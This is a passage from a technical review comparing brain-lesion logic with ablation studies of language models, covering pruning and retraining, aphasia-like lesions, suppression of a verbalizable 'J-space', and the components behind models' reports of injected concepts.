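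The parallel with immediate changes in a brain is imperfect too. Brain regions usually send signals in both directions, whereas a transformer's earlier layers can't respond to damage in later ones until the model has generated a token and processed it as input. While generating text, the model may also do a task another way, such as working through a sum in steps instead of answering at once. This is more like a patient adopting a new strategy than like rebalancing.

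Counterweights resemble Sprague's cats, in which one superior colliculus suppressed the other. In the cats, however, the suppression continued after the first lesion and ended only after a second. A counterweight's response to the core stops without a second intervention, because the core was driving it. The first Mistral neuron in the table shows both patterns. Half of its opposition disappears when the core becomes neutral. The other half, 0.393, remains, and overriding the neuron as well would raise the margin for the right answer by that amount, much as Sprague's second lesion restored the cats' responses.

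### Breakage and diaschisis

Diaschisis, in which an undamaged region loses function because a damaged one has stopped sending it input, is closer to downstream breakage than to self-repair. The relays are a mild example. The relay in the table contributes 0.112 in the intact model and 0.070 when the core is neutral, so it loses more than a third of its contribution although nobody altered it directly. The name movers that copied "John" after Wang and colleagues altered earlier heads are a severe example.

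The analogy with diaschisis fails in at least two ways. Diaschisis tends to fade, but a relay will never recover by itself because its weights stay as they were. A region affected by diaschisis is also less active or less excitable than normal, whereas a relay would work normally as soon as it received its old input, which a researcher can copy from an intact run. In this respect, breakage is more like a disconnection, such as the one that left Dejerine's patient able to write but not read.

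The other difference is that an ablation can also spoof later components by giving them misleading input, as it did with those name movers, which had enough input. Someone who expects only a loss of input, as in diaschisis, will overlook these errors.

### Retraining as rehabilitation

Engineers often prune a language model, removing parts to make it smaller and faster, and then train it briefly to regain what it lost. This retraining is the closest equivalent a model has to rehabilitation. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed whole layers from four models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, then retrained them on examples of several skills. The table gives each score as a percentage of the model's score before pruning. Function calling means writing a correct request to a software tool.

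| Model | Layers removed | Function calling: pruned | after 1M tokens | Maths: pruned | after 1M tokens | after 4.48M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0 | 88 | 7 | 38 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0 | 54 | 0 | 21 | 29 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 5 | 93 | 6 | 15 | 34 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 4 | 97 | 2 | 21 | 37 |

Pruning almost abolished function calling and maths in every model, but function calling recovered much faster with retraining. Someone who tested OLMo only after the first million tokens of retraining would conclude that the damage had spared function calling and impaired maths. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph's retrained reading network could have misled researchers in the same way. The pattern of abilities after retraining shows which skills are easy to relearn, and can be a poor guide to what the lesion removed.

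Slow progress can also be mistaken for a permanent loss. In short trials of up to 300,000 tokens, Qwen and SmolLM2 improved so little at maths that the fitted curves predicted a gain of no more than a tenth of the original score. With 4.48 million tokens, they reached 29% and 34%. But the longer training reduced SmolLM2's function calling from 93% to 77%.

Recovery also depended on which weights were retrained. In three of the four models, retraining only the last three layers restored less performance than making small adjustments throughout the network. The average score across the six skills tested was 5 to 18 percentage points lower.

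Some losses may persist however long the model is trained. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a quarter of its layers removed. A gap remained on tasks requiring written answers, even with retraining of all the remaining weights or about ten times as much data. This is compatible with the gains that Dhoka and colleagues found, since more training can help without restoring the original ability.

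A pruned model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) removed attention heads and parts of MLP layers from Llama models. Pruning 30% of an 8-billion-parameter model reduced its instruction-following score from 0.74 to 0.41. Knowledge and reasoning declined more slowly, keeping over half of their original accuracy at 50% pruning. Retraining improved instruction following the most, and retraining on general instructions appeared to help more than retraining on maths problems, even on a maths test. The average gains across all tests were only about 0.01. Still, Salim and colleagues make a plausible case that many of the pruned models' wrong answers came from a failure to respond in the expected form.

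They also ranked the surviving parts by estimated importance before and after pruning, without any retraining. When they removed 10% of the model, the two rankings correlated at 0.95 or higher. When they removed 50%, the correlation was between 0.69 and 0.77. Heavy damage thus changes how much the surviving parts matter before any relearning begins.

A patient in rehabilitation has no uninjured copy of their own brain to learn from, whereas Dhoka and colleagues trained each damaged model on answers written by its intact original, keeping only those that demonstrated the skill. Retraining raised Llama's score for producing correctly structured data to 149% of the original, which Dhoka and colleagues rightly don't count as recovery.

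Using an intact model as the teacher would be a particular problem in a study of self-knowledge. If the teacher's answers included statements about what it can do, the damaged copy would learn to make the same claims, whether or not it had regained the skills.

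## Do lesions in language models separate one ability from another?

Retraining can change which deficits a damaged model shows, so a dissociation is easier to interpret when researchers test the model right after damaging it. Two 2026 studies did this using methods from clinical work on aphasia, and a third suppressed a small part of a model's activity to see which tasks depended on it. All three found damage that impaired some abilities more than others, but it is hard to tell whether the abilities are separate or the impaired ones are just easier to disrupt.

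### Symptoms of aphasia in damaged models

Roll and colleagues lesioned one weight matrix in one layer at a time. They zeroed each of its weights with a probability of 25, 50, 75 or 100%, which gave 2,528 lesions across five models. Each lesioned model answered 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, a text-only adaptation of a clinical test. Some prompts asked the model to describe a happy childhood memory or repeat the word "catastrophe", and others asked questions such as whether you cut grass with an axe. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each answer for 21 symptoms, including invented words, missing function words and unclear meaning.

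Attention lesions and MLP lesions caused symptoms about equally often. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of answers after attention lesions and 59.4% after MLP lesions. To compare the mix of symptoms, Roll and colleagues treated the 21 symptom rates as a vector, the symptom profile, and measured the distance between the two profiles, which was 3.73 percentage points. Raising lesion severity by one step, for example from 50 to 75%, typically moved the profile by 3.68 points, so the choice between attention and MLP changed the profile about as much as zeroing another quarter of the weights. With complete lesions, the distance between the attention and MLP profiles grew to 8.05 points. At 25% severity, the pattern was reversed in Gemma and Llama.

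In a double dissociation, attention lesions would cause more of some symptoms and MLP lesions more of others. Six symptoms, including unclear meaning and drifting off topic, were more common after MLP lesions, by an average of 1.25 points. The other 15 differed by an average of 0.08 points, and the eight largest differences all went in the same direction. After correction for the number of symptoms tested, only unclear meaning and false starts differed significantly. Roll and colleagues conclude that attention damage mainly impairs phonology and fluency, but false starts are a fluency symptom and were more common after MLP damage. On this evidence, the two types of lesion differ in degree.

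The MLP matrices in these models also have more weights than the attention matrices, so zeroing the same fraction may do more damage. To allow for this, Roll and colleagues paired MLP lesions in two of the models with attention lesions that changed the next-token predictions by a similar amount. The profiles within a pair still differed by a median of 28.3 points, but the profile of a single lesion is noisy. In a smaller test, profiles differed by 13.5 points on average when only the random choice of weights within a matrix changed, and by 17.3 points between key and MLP lesions. A classifier given the profile of one lesion could tell attention damage from MLP damage about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

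The researchers also replaced the lesioned weights with the average of their row or column. These averages are further from zero than the average of the whole matrix, so they better test whether the choice of zero matters. The replacements changed the model's predictions about as much as zeroing did, but the difference between key and MLP damage in the generated text only loosely resembled the difference found with zeroing. The cosine similarity between the two differences was 0.38 for row averages and 0.40 for column averages, compared with 0.81 for the matrix average.

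Lesions at different depths produced something closer to a double dissociation. Missing function words and word endings were most common after lesions to the earliest layers, whereas sound-like errors and false starts peaked about 60% of the way through the network. However, the researchers rescaled each symptom from its own lowest rate to its own highest, so a tiny rise looks as big as a large one. On average, a syntactic symptom appeared in 1.1% of the lesioned models' answers and a phonological one in 0.2%. With symptoms this rare, the results can show where damage is most likely to cause each one, but they can hardly show that early lesions leave phonology intact.

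Larger models tolerated these lesions better. Removing a whole matrix from one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model caused no detectable symptoms. Zeroing 25% of the weights in the MLP gate matrices of several layers at once made 41% of answers loop, while the same damage to key matrices left the rate near 2%. Because this compares two lesions on only one symptom, it shows that gate damage is more harmful at this severity, but not that the key matrices support some other ability.

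### Searching for a syndrome

Human aphasia symptoms tend to occur in recognisable groups. Roll and colleagues examined human and language-model texts that speech-language pathologists had annotated. They found that 50 of 306 human texts fitted the template of a classical syndrome, while none of 255 model texts did. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes an attempt to produce such syndromes by searching for them.

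People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly, in short phrases that often lack function words and endings, but understand others fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little, and understand poorly. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people retelling Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. For any text, it estimates the probability of healthy speech, of three classes of aphasia, and of a "model scramble", the loops and stray brackets that broken models produce and patients don't. The search for attention heads then had three steps:

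1. Knock out each head alone and rank the heads by how Broca-like (or Wernicke-like) the model's answer becomes.
2. Knock out heads together, adding them in this order, until the classifier gives the target type a probability above 50%.
3. Restore every head that isn't needed to stay above 50%. In the final set, restoring any single head brings the probability down to 50% or less.

Across 11 models and two tasks, the search succeeded in 15 of 22 attempts for Broca's aphasia and 17 of 22 for Wernicke's. With 101 attention heads ablated, Llama-2-13B-chat told the story of Cinderella as "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

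When asked whether it knew the story, the same model still answered yes. The researchers had selected for this apparent separation between self-report and ability. For every model except Pythia-6.9B, which answered no even when intact, they rejected any Cinderella lesion after which the model answered no. The "yes" could also be a resource artefact. It may also be true, because a model that can't tell the story might still recognise its plot. Multiple-choice questions about Cinderella would show whether it did.

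The Broca and Wernicke lesions share more heads than chance would produce. One system that can break down in different ways would explain this better than separate circuits for fluent grammar and coherent meaning, which should produce lesions with different heads. Two random sets of 100 heads from a model with 1,024 would share about 10 (100 × 100 / 1,024). The search found both lesions for the same model and task in 13 cases. Together these pairs shared 517 heads, about three times as many as expected by chance, and the excess was significant in 11 of the 13. The median pair shared 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion.

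However, the overlap doesn't rule out separate circuits. Each search stops once it finds a set of heads that works, and a set with less overlap might also work. The ranking also steers both searches towards the same heads. When removing a head made the answer more Broca-like, it usually made it more Wernicke-like too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93. This may be because removing any important head makes the text less like healthy speech, so the classifier raises the probability of every kind of aphasia.

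The lesioned models' answers to new prompts are stronger evidence against separate circuits. A person with Broca's aphasia has it in every conversation, but the lesions produced the type of aphasia they were selected to produce in only 1 of 184 answers to other prompts. They still made the models worse at other tasks. The median number of correct answers to 15 short questions on comprehension and repetition fell from 8.5 to 4, and the probability of the right answer to exam questions typically fell by more than half. The search had therefore found general damage that happened to look like a particular aphasia on the answer used for selection. This isn't a double dissociation, since neither type of lesion had a stable effect of its own.

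The models' activations differ somewhat between the types. The researchers took the average difference between a model's activations on transcripts from patients and from healthy speakers, and added it to the activations of an intact model. The classifier then labeled 67 of 153 answers to new prompts as the targeted type. So a model may represent the difference between two kinds of speech without having separate heads for them.

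The aphasia-like pattern was easy to remove, but removing it rarely brought back normal language. In the median lesion, restoring a single head while the model read the prompt removed the pattern for 83% of the lesioned heads. But 80% of the resulting answers were scrambled, and only 13% resembled healthy speech. Removing a random direction from the activations also eliminated the pattern in 50 or 51 of 54 lesions, nearly as often as removing the direction for the targeted aphasia (53). So if a symptom disappears when a part is restored, that is poor evidence that the part supplied the missing ability.

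### Suppressing the J-space

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) targeted the content of a model's activity instead of particular components. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and started from global workspace theory, the theory that information becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes it available to many specialised systems. People can usually put such information into words, so the researchers looked for activity that a model is ready to put into words.

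They measured how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final residual stream at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂(final stream at position t′) / ∂(stream at position t), for t′ ≥ t

Combining J with the matrix that converts the final stream into logits gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Activity along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to write "spider", now or later. Typically only about 25 of these directions are active at once, and the J-space is the part of the activity that such a small set can account for. It explains less than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. Its content is meaningful from about a third of the way through the network until shortly before the output.

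The J-space can contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Sonnet completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" is active. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space by removing the residual stream's component along the ten most active directions at each token, over a band of layers. They exempted words that the intact model was likely to write next, so that the ablation wouldn't simply block the answer. They varied the range of layers to make the ablation lighter or heavier. This method ablates activations rather than weights, and zeroing a fixed set of weights can't imitate it because the removed directions change from token to token with what the model is processing.

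The researchers tested the ablated model on 14 tasks. Even the heaviest ablation had almost no effect on answering multiple-choice exam questions, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable, finding the odd one out or extracting answers from a passage. Accuracy on two-step reasoning, as in the spider question, fell to nearly zero. The ablated Sonnet also did worse than the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on translation, summaries, analogies, trivia, a simple cipher and writing sonnets.

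This is a single dissociation, and difficulty could explain much of it. In most of the spared tasks the model chooses an option or copies a phrase, while in most of the impaired ones it has to produce something. The ablation spared factual knowledge when the model could pick from a list but impaired it in the trivia test, where the model had to supply the answer. People also find it easier to recognise an answer than to recall it. The trivia result seems at odds with Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space.

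The need to produce an answer can't fully explain the impairment, because Sonnet could still solve many maths problems after the ablation if it wrote out its reasoning. The ablation hurt its performance on the same problems much more when it didn't write out the steps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written text holds intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to hold. That is plausible, but writing out the steps also makes a problem easier, so this result doesn't rule out difficulty as the explanation either.

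The comparison with Haiku could give stronger evidence. If the ablated Sonnet beats Haiku on a spared task, the two models' scores cross, which the loss of a single resource can't cause. But Haiku is a different model, not a Sonnet with another lesion, so we could infer little about how Sonnet is organised even if the scores crossed.

### When a report changes and behaviour doesn't

Difficulty is a less convincing explanation when an intervention replaces one answer with another, because a loss of capacity might make a model wrong or vague but wouldn't make it give the specific answer the intervention substitutes. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet passages in a language such as Spanish and swapped the J-space directions for "Spanish" and "French" while it read the question. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author in that language,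 it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Yet it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Results were similar across eight passages.

The report and the continuation must have used different information, or different copies of the same information. But the exchange affected only the question, so the model could still use the Spanish words of the passage when continuing it. The dissociation is also in one direction only. A double dissociation would require another intervention that switched the continuation to French and left the report correct.

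One experiment did produce effects in both directions. Gurnee and colleagues described something without naming it, for example a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. They asked the model either to name the country or to name one that the sentence was not describing. They then removed the direction for the implied word, such as "France", from either the early or the late layers of the J-space's range. Across 63 such items, the effects were as follows:

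| Direction removed from | Naming the implied concept | Avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Nearly unchanged | Fails about five times as often |
| Late layers | Less likely to succeed | Fails even less often |

This is a double dissociation by Teuber's definition. It also meets Shallice's stricter condition, because the model is better at naming the word after the early ablation and better at avoiding it after the late one. Difficulty can't explain why the late ablation impaired only naming, although avoiding a word may well be harder than naming it. Removing the direction for another concept of the same kind from the early layers affected avoidance less, so the damage was fairly specific.

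These results don't show that the model has separate modules for naming and avoiding a word, because both scores measure the probability of that same word. Late in the network, the word's direction pushes the model to write it, so removing that direction almost automatically makes naming fail and avoidance succeed. More surprisingly, the early direction helps the model avoid writing the word. As in Plaut's network, the dissociation reveals two stages with different roles rather than a separate stage for each task.

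Gurnee and colleagues also tested how far reports depend on the J-space. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. For each concept, they split the model's usual representation into a J-space part, which accounted for 6 to 7% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers also kept the concept from re-entering the J-space later in the model. This result partly follows from the method, because the researchers defined the J-space by its effect on the words a model writes, but that definition didn't guarantee that the rest of the representation would have so little effect.

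When asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, Sonnet normally uses the language of thoughts and feelings. With the J-space suppressed in the first third of its range, Sonnet still wrote fluently about its own processing, but in a flat and mechanical style. Opus 4.6 graded all the answers and found far less experiential language in those from Sonnet, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 itself under this ablation. Disturbances of the same size in other directions left the scores near normal. In Haiku, the ablation destroyed coherence before it reduced experiential language.

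The ablation also flattened the models' descriptions of other people's experience, such as that of a person waiting by the phone for news they dread. It flattened their stories too, although the quality of the stories fell only slightly. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general. These results don't show that the models' original self-descriptions were accurate, or that they depended on the inner states they described.

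### The neuroscientists' reservations

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including two of the neuroscientists who developed the brain version of global workspace theory. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the discovery a landmark and interpret the ablation as a selective loss of flexible reasoning. They were not fully independent reviewers, since they exchanged several rounds of comments with one of the study's authors while the work was still changing, and one of their proposals inspired the test of naming and avoiding a concept.

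They list several differences from the brain:

- **Entry.** In people, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all. The first draft of the study hadn't shown this for the J-space. A later experiment found that an input halfway between two countries settles on one of them in the later layers, which they accept as partial evidence.
- **Capacity.** About 25 active directions is far more than the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. Many of the directions overlap in meaning, however, and a further analysis suggested about six distinct ideas at a time.
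- **Recurrence.** Loops between brain regions sustain activity in the human workspace. A transformer has no such loops within a single pass, although it can read back the text it has written.
- **Anatomy.** The theory predicts neurons that specialise in broadcasting. The J-space consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else.

The last difference limits what weight lesions could show about the J-space. If the same units carry both J-space content and the rest of the model's activity, zeroing their weights will damage both. In that case, failing to find a weight lesion that impairs reasoning but spares fluent language would not be evidence against the dissociation found by intervening on activations.

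Dehaene and Naccache also doubt that suppressing the J-space resembles the loss of consciousness in sleep or coma, because a model has nothing like the brainstem systems that keep an animal awake. They suggested further tests, including one based on trace conditioning, in which an animal must link two events across a gap in time. In the language-model version, "violin" at the start of a sequence always predicts "river" after a varying number of words. In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space impaired the prediction across longer gaps but not when the words were adjacent. A longer gap also makes the task harder, so this result needs the same check for difficulty as the 14-task battery.

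They also propose studying self-knowledge directly, by testing whether the J-space encodes how confident a model is and where its knowledge ends. So far they have only hints, such as the word "damn" becoming active in the J-space when a model fails to suppress a thought it was told to avoid.

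## Which components do a model's introspective reports depend on?

Researchers have used ablations to directly study a model's reports about whether it notices a concept injected into its activations and how confident it is in an answer. For both kinds of report, changing one component at a time often has little effect, but changing many together can have a large one.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied injected concepts, mostly in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They followed Lindsey's protocol with 500 concepts, injecting each at layer 37 of 62, and scored two abilities separately. Detection is the share of injection trials on which the model said it noticed an injected thought. For forced identification, the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, including the "yes", so that the model only had to name the concept.

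The model never claimed to detect anything when no concept was injected. When one was, the model detected it on 38% of trials, averaged across concepts. It never detected 63 of the concepts, and it detected 55 others at least 90% of the time.

### One layer at a time

Macar and colleagues replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing any single attention layer's output hardly changed detection. Among the MLP layers, replacing layer 45's output had the largest effect, cutting detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. Layer 45 was also the only layer whose output, when copied from an injection run into a run without one, clearly made the model more likely to claim a detection.

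Macar and colleagues suggest two explanations for the attention result: several attention circuits may be redundant, or the mechanism may run mainly through MLP layers. They took the 50 heads with the strongest estimated influence on the answer and, rather than ablating them one by one, trained classifiers to tell the concepts the model usually detects from those it usually misses. Adding a head's output to the residual stream barely changed the classifiers' accuracy (−0.1 percentage points on average). This tests what information a head adds, not whether the model needs the head. A head that pushed the answer towards "yes" equally for every concept wouldn't improve the classifiers' accuracy, even if the model needed it.

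### Evidence carriers and gates

The researchers examined the MLP layers using transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate an MLP layer with many more units, only a few of which are active at once. These units, called features, are usually easier to interpret than neurons.

They picked out the 200 features that pushed the answer most strongly towards "no" and called them gates. The strongest is in layer 45. In ordinary text it responds to words that lead up to an emphatic "no". It is most active when there is no injection and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger. Hundreds of thousands of other features, which Macar and colleagues call evidence carriers, become more active with a stronger injection. Some respond to a particular subject, such as geology when the concept is granite, and others to interjections in informal writing. The proposed mechanism has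 three steps:

1. The injected concept activates evidence carriers, mostly in the layers just after the injection.
2. The evidence carriers suppress the gates, which are in layers 45 to 61.
3. With the gates suppressed, the model's default "no" weakens and it can answer "yes".

The second step has direct support. When the researchers kept the injection in place but returned the evidence carriers to the activity they have without it, the main gate's activity roughly doubled. The table shows the model's answers when they did the same to each group of features.

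| Features returned to their uninjected activity | Detection | Forced identification |
|---|---|---|
| Gates (up to 200) | 39.5% → 10.1% | 57.7% → 46.2% |
| Evidence carriers (441,000) | 38.6% → 13.8% | 57.7% → 38.3% |

Changing a small number of evidence carriers had little effect on detection, and changing the 200 features that most strongly promote "yes" had no measurable effect. The model therefore seems to report an injection because whatever makes it answer "no" is suppressed, rather than because other features promote "yes".

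A transcoder only approximates the layer it imitates, so its features may not match the model's own units of computation. But the researchers made the changes in the real model, and these affected its answers, so these directions in the MLP outputs matter even if dividing them into features is partly a convenience.

### Restoring a gate and deleting it

Macar and colleagues call these interventions ablations, but they didn't set the gates to zero. They changed the output of each MLP layer by

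change = (target activity − current activity) × the feature's output direction

and used the feature's activity without an injection as the target. Since gates are usually more active without an injection, "ablating" a gate usually increased its activity.

Deleting a gate should have the opposite effect. As an invented example, suppose a gate's activity is 10 without an injection and 4 with one, and the gate lowers the margin of "yes" over "no" by its activity. Everything else in the model adds 7 to the margin.

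| | Margin without an injection | Margin with an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 7 − 10 = −3 ("no") | 7 − 4 = 3 ("yes") |
| Gate restored to 10 | 7 − 10 = −3 ("no") | 7 − 10 = −3 ("no") |
| Gate deleted | 7 − 0 = 7 ("yes") | 7 − 0 = 7 ("yes") |

Restoring the gate makes the model miss every injection, and deleting it makes the model report an injection on every trial, even when there was none. In both cases, the model's answer no longer depends on whether there was an injection. A researcher who deleted the gate and ran only injection trials would think detection had improved. They would need sham trials, in which nothing is injected, to discover the false alarms.

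The closest real test to deleting gates completely was to copy their lowered activity from runs with an injection into runs without one. The model then falsely claimed to detect an injected thought on up to 25.1% of trials. Complete deletion might produce more false claims, although any remaining gates or other components could offset part of the effect.

A weight lesion can only remove what a component does, so zeroing the weights of the MLP in layer 45 would remove its gates along with everything else the layer does. We shouldn't expect this to reproduce the fall from 39.0% to 24.2%, because in that experiment the researchers restored the layer's normal output, including its push towards "no".

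Some removals improve detection, much as a second lesion restored vision in Sprague's cats. Removing a direction tied to refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

### Changing 32 heads together

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found a much larger role for attention in three smaller models: Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled words in the prompt, or at none of them, and the model had to answer with that word's label or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't infer the injection from its own text and nobody had to interpret a free-form reply.

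The models named the right position on 44 to 66% of injection trials, averaged over six sets of labels, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. These rates are for concepts the researchers selected because the models located them well. The models correctly answered "none" on 63 to 89% of trials without an injection, and Llama had the most false alarms.

The researchers then searched the middle layers for a set of 32 heads that would change the answer when altered together. In one direction, they ran the model with an injection but set the heads' outputs to their values without one. In the other, they ran it without an injection but set the heads' outputs to their values with one. They trained a separate selection of heads for each direction and tested it on new concepts and new words. They call the selected heads gate heads, but these are different from the gates of Macar and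 colleagues, which are MLP features that promote "no".

| Model | "None" after an injection | Same, gate heads restored | Position named with no injection | Same, gate heads given injected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.7% | 81.5% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3% | 60.7% | 37.2% | 69.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 80.7% | 12.2% | 62.6% |

The gate heads make up only 3 to 4% of each model's heads, but restoring them closed 85 to 94% of the gap in the rate of "none" answers between runs with and without an injection.

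Zou and colleagues also restored heads one at a time and measured how many correct answers each model lost. Restoring most heads had almost no effect. The main exceptions were one or two heads in a later layer of each model, which the researchers call router heads. During an injection, these heads attend more to the token just after the altered word. When the researchers forced them to attend to the token after a different word, the models named that word's position on 63% (Qwen), 70% (Llama) and 36% (Gemma) of trials.

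To separate the two roles, the researchers ran a crossed experiment. In a run without an injection, they replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at another position.

| Model | Named the router heads' position | Named the gate heads' position | Named each other position, on average |
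|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.0% | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8% | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.1% | 4.9% | 2.0% |

The models reported the position indicated by the router heads. Llama named the gate heads' position even less often than an unrelated one, so the gate heads seem to contribute little information about where the injection was. But the router heads can't produce a report alone. When the researchers restored the gate heads in an injection run and supplied the router heads with outputs from an injection, the models still answered "none" on 54 to 76% of trials.

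The two roles aren't fully separate, because restoring only the router heads also raised the rate of "none" answers by 6 to 14 percentage points. The experiment is still better evidence of two roles than restoring either group alone would be, because it tests two competing signals of the same kind in one run, and general damage can't explain why one prevails.

### Did the single ablations hide a joint dependence?

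In the models of Zou and colleagues, heads that seemed unimportant alone clearly mattered as a group. This can happen without the heads being redundant, if each makes a small contribution and the contributions add up. Suppose a position leads "none" by 3 logits and each of 32 heads contributes 0.15 to that lead. Restoring one head reduces the lead to 2.85, so the answer stays the same. Restoring all 32 removes 4.8 logits, so the answer changes to "none". No head in this example can substitute for another, but the answer depends only on which option is ahead, so it doesn't reveal the small effect of a single head.

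The published figures fit this account. Restoring the 32 gate heads raised the rate of "none" answers by 35 to 57 percentage points, an average of 1.1 to 1.8 points per head. An effect that small would be very hard to detect among the roughly one thousand heads in each model. Inferring redundancy would require measuring each head's effect on the lead over "none" and finding that the 32 effects add up to less than the joint effect.

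Two other results suggest that the reports depend on more than 32 heads. With 16 heads, the trained selections didn't clearly beat random heads from the same layers in every model and direction. Zou and colleagues chose 32 because selections of that size did. The selections for the two directions also shared only 16 to 18 heads. Chance overlap would be about five in Qwen and eight in the other models, so the choice of heads matters, but quite different sets can have similar effects.

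It is harder to tell whether Macar and colleagues' attention result also misses a joint dependence. Replacing an attention layer removes the contribution of every head in it, but the gate heads in the smaller models were spread over four to eight layers, with at most 12 in any one layer. If Gemma 3 27B has a similar group of heads, replacing one layer at a time would leave most of them working. Macar and colleagues conclude that attention layers collectively help carry the signal, although no single head is critical.

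However, attention might be essential in Zou and colleagues' task and nearly dispensable in Lindsey's. Zou and colleagues injected the concept at one word, and the model answered several tokens later, so attention had to carry the information from that word to the answer. In Lindsey's protocol, the vector is also present at the token where the answer begins, so an MLP layer there can respond to it directly.

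The models and injections differ too. The largest model that Zou and colleagues tested has fewer than half the parameters of Gemma 3 27B, and they injected concepts in the first few layers, while Macar and colleagues injected them more than halfway through the model. Zou and colleagues didn't study MLP layers, so the heads they found could feed features like the gates that Macar and colleagues found. The ablation method is a less likely cause of the disagreement, since both groups replaced outputs with values from runs without an injection.

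The newer study shows that a model's reports of an injection can depend on a group of heads even when single ablations have almost no effect. It doesn't show that Gemma 3 27B's reports depend on such a group. Replacing the attention outputs of several of that model's layers at once would test this directly.

### Detecting an injection and naming it

Returning the gates in Gemma 3 27B to their uninjected activity removed 74% of detections but only 20% of correct identifications. This is close to a single dissociation, but a difference in difficulty between the two tasks could explain part of it. In forced identification, the researchers have already supplied the "yes", and the injected vector makes the model more likely to produce the right word. Naming the concept might therefore be easier than detecting the injection, and so less affected by the same damage.

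A double dissociation would also need a lesion that impairs naming and spares detection. Changing the evidence carriers doesn't meet this requirement, since it removed 64% of detections as well as 34% of identifications. The two interventions do show the crossover that Shallice required to rule out the loss of a single resource. Detection was slightly better after changing the carriers than after changing the gates (13.8% against 10.1%), while identification was better after changing the gates (46.2% against 38.3%). But the difference in detection is under four points and comes from tests on 100 concepts whose detection rates vary widely, so it could easily be noise.

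In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In one experiment, they stopped the injection just before Qwen began to answer. Qwen still detected the injection about as often, but stopping early made it mention the injected concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers. For earlier layers, stopping made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept.

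In another experiment, putting the concept's name into the conversation before asking about an injection raised correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4. Neither model reported an injection when the name appeared without one, so they weren't simply reacting to an odd word in the text.

The models' mistakes also suggest that naming the concept is a separate process from detecting the injection. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Wrong guesses typically appeared about 12 words into the answer, and correct ones about 15 to 43 words in, depending on the injection layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened without identifying it, and then guess. On this view, correct guesses come later because the continuing injection needs time to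 shift the model away from its default guess.

That would make "identification" a doubtful half of a double dissociation between two kinds of self-knowledge. The injected vector may simply push the model to say "bread", like the push towards "love" described earlier, without the model registering that state. Stopping the injection also removes the stimulus but leaves every component intact, so it isn't a lesion.

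Detection is a confounded measure in these models too. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where it reported injections in itself more often than in another model, a strong injection led it to say, on 29% of trials, that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald therefore ran the timing experiment only at layers and strengths where the claims about other models were rare.

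The word "content-agnostic" also needs some care, because detection depends on what the researcher injects, even if the model can't say what it was. Qwen's wrong guesses show little trace of the injected concept, but in Gemma 3 27B the detection rate ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the concept. When Zou and colleagues injected random vectors of the same length as their concept vectors, the models named a position no more often than with no injection, apart from a negligible difference in Qwen.

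Models may locate some concepts better than others partly because the gate heads pick up some changes better. Zou and colleagues compared concepts that the models located well with concepts they located badly. For the well-located concepts, the largest component of the change in the gate heads' keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large, but the heads' queries responded to it 1.2 to 1.8 times as strongly, mostly because their direction was closer to that of the component.

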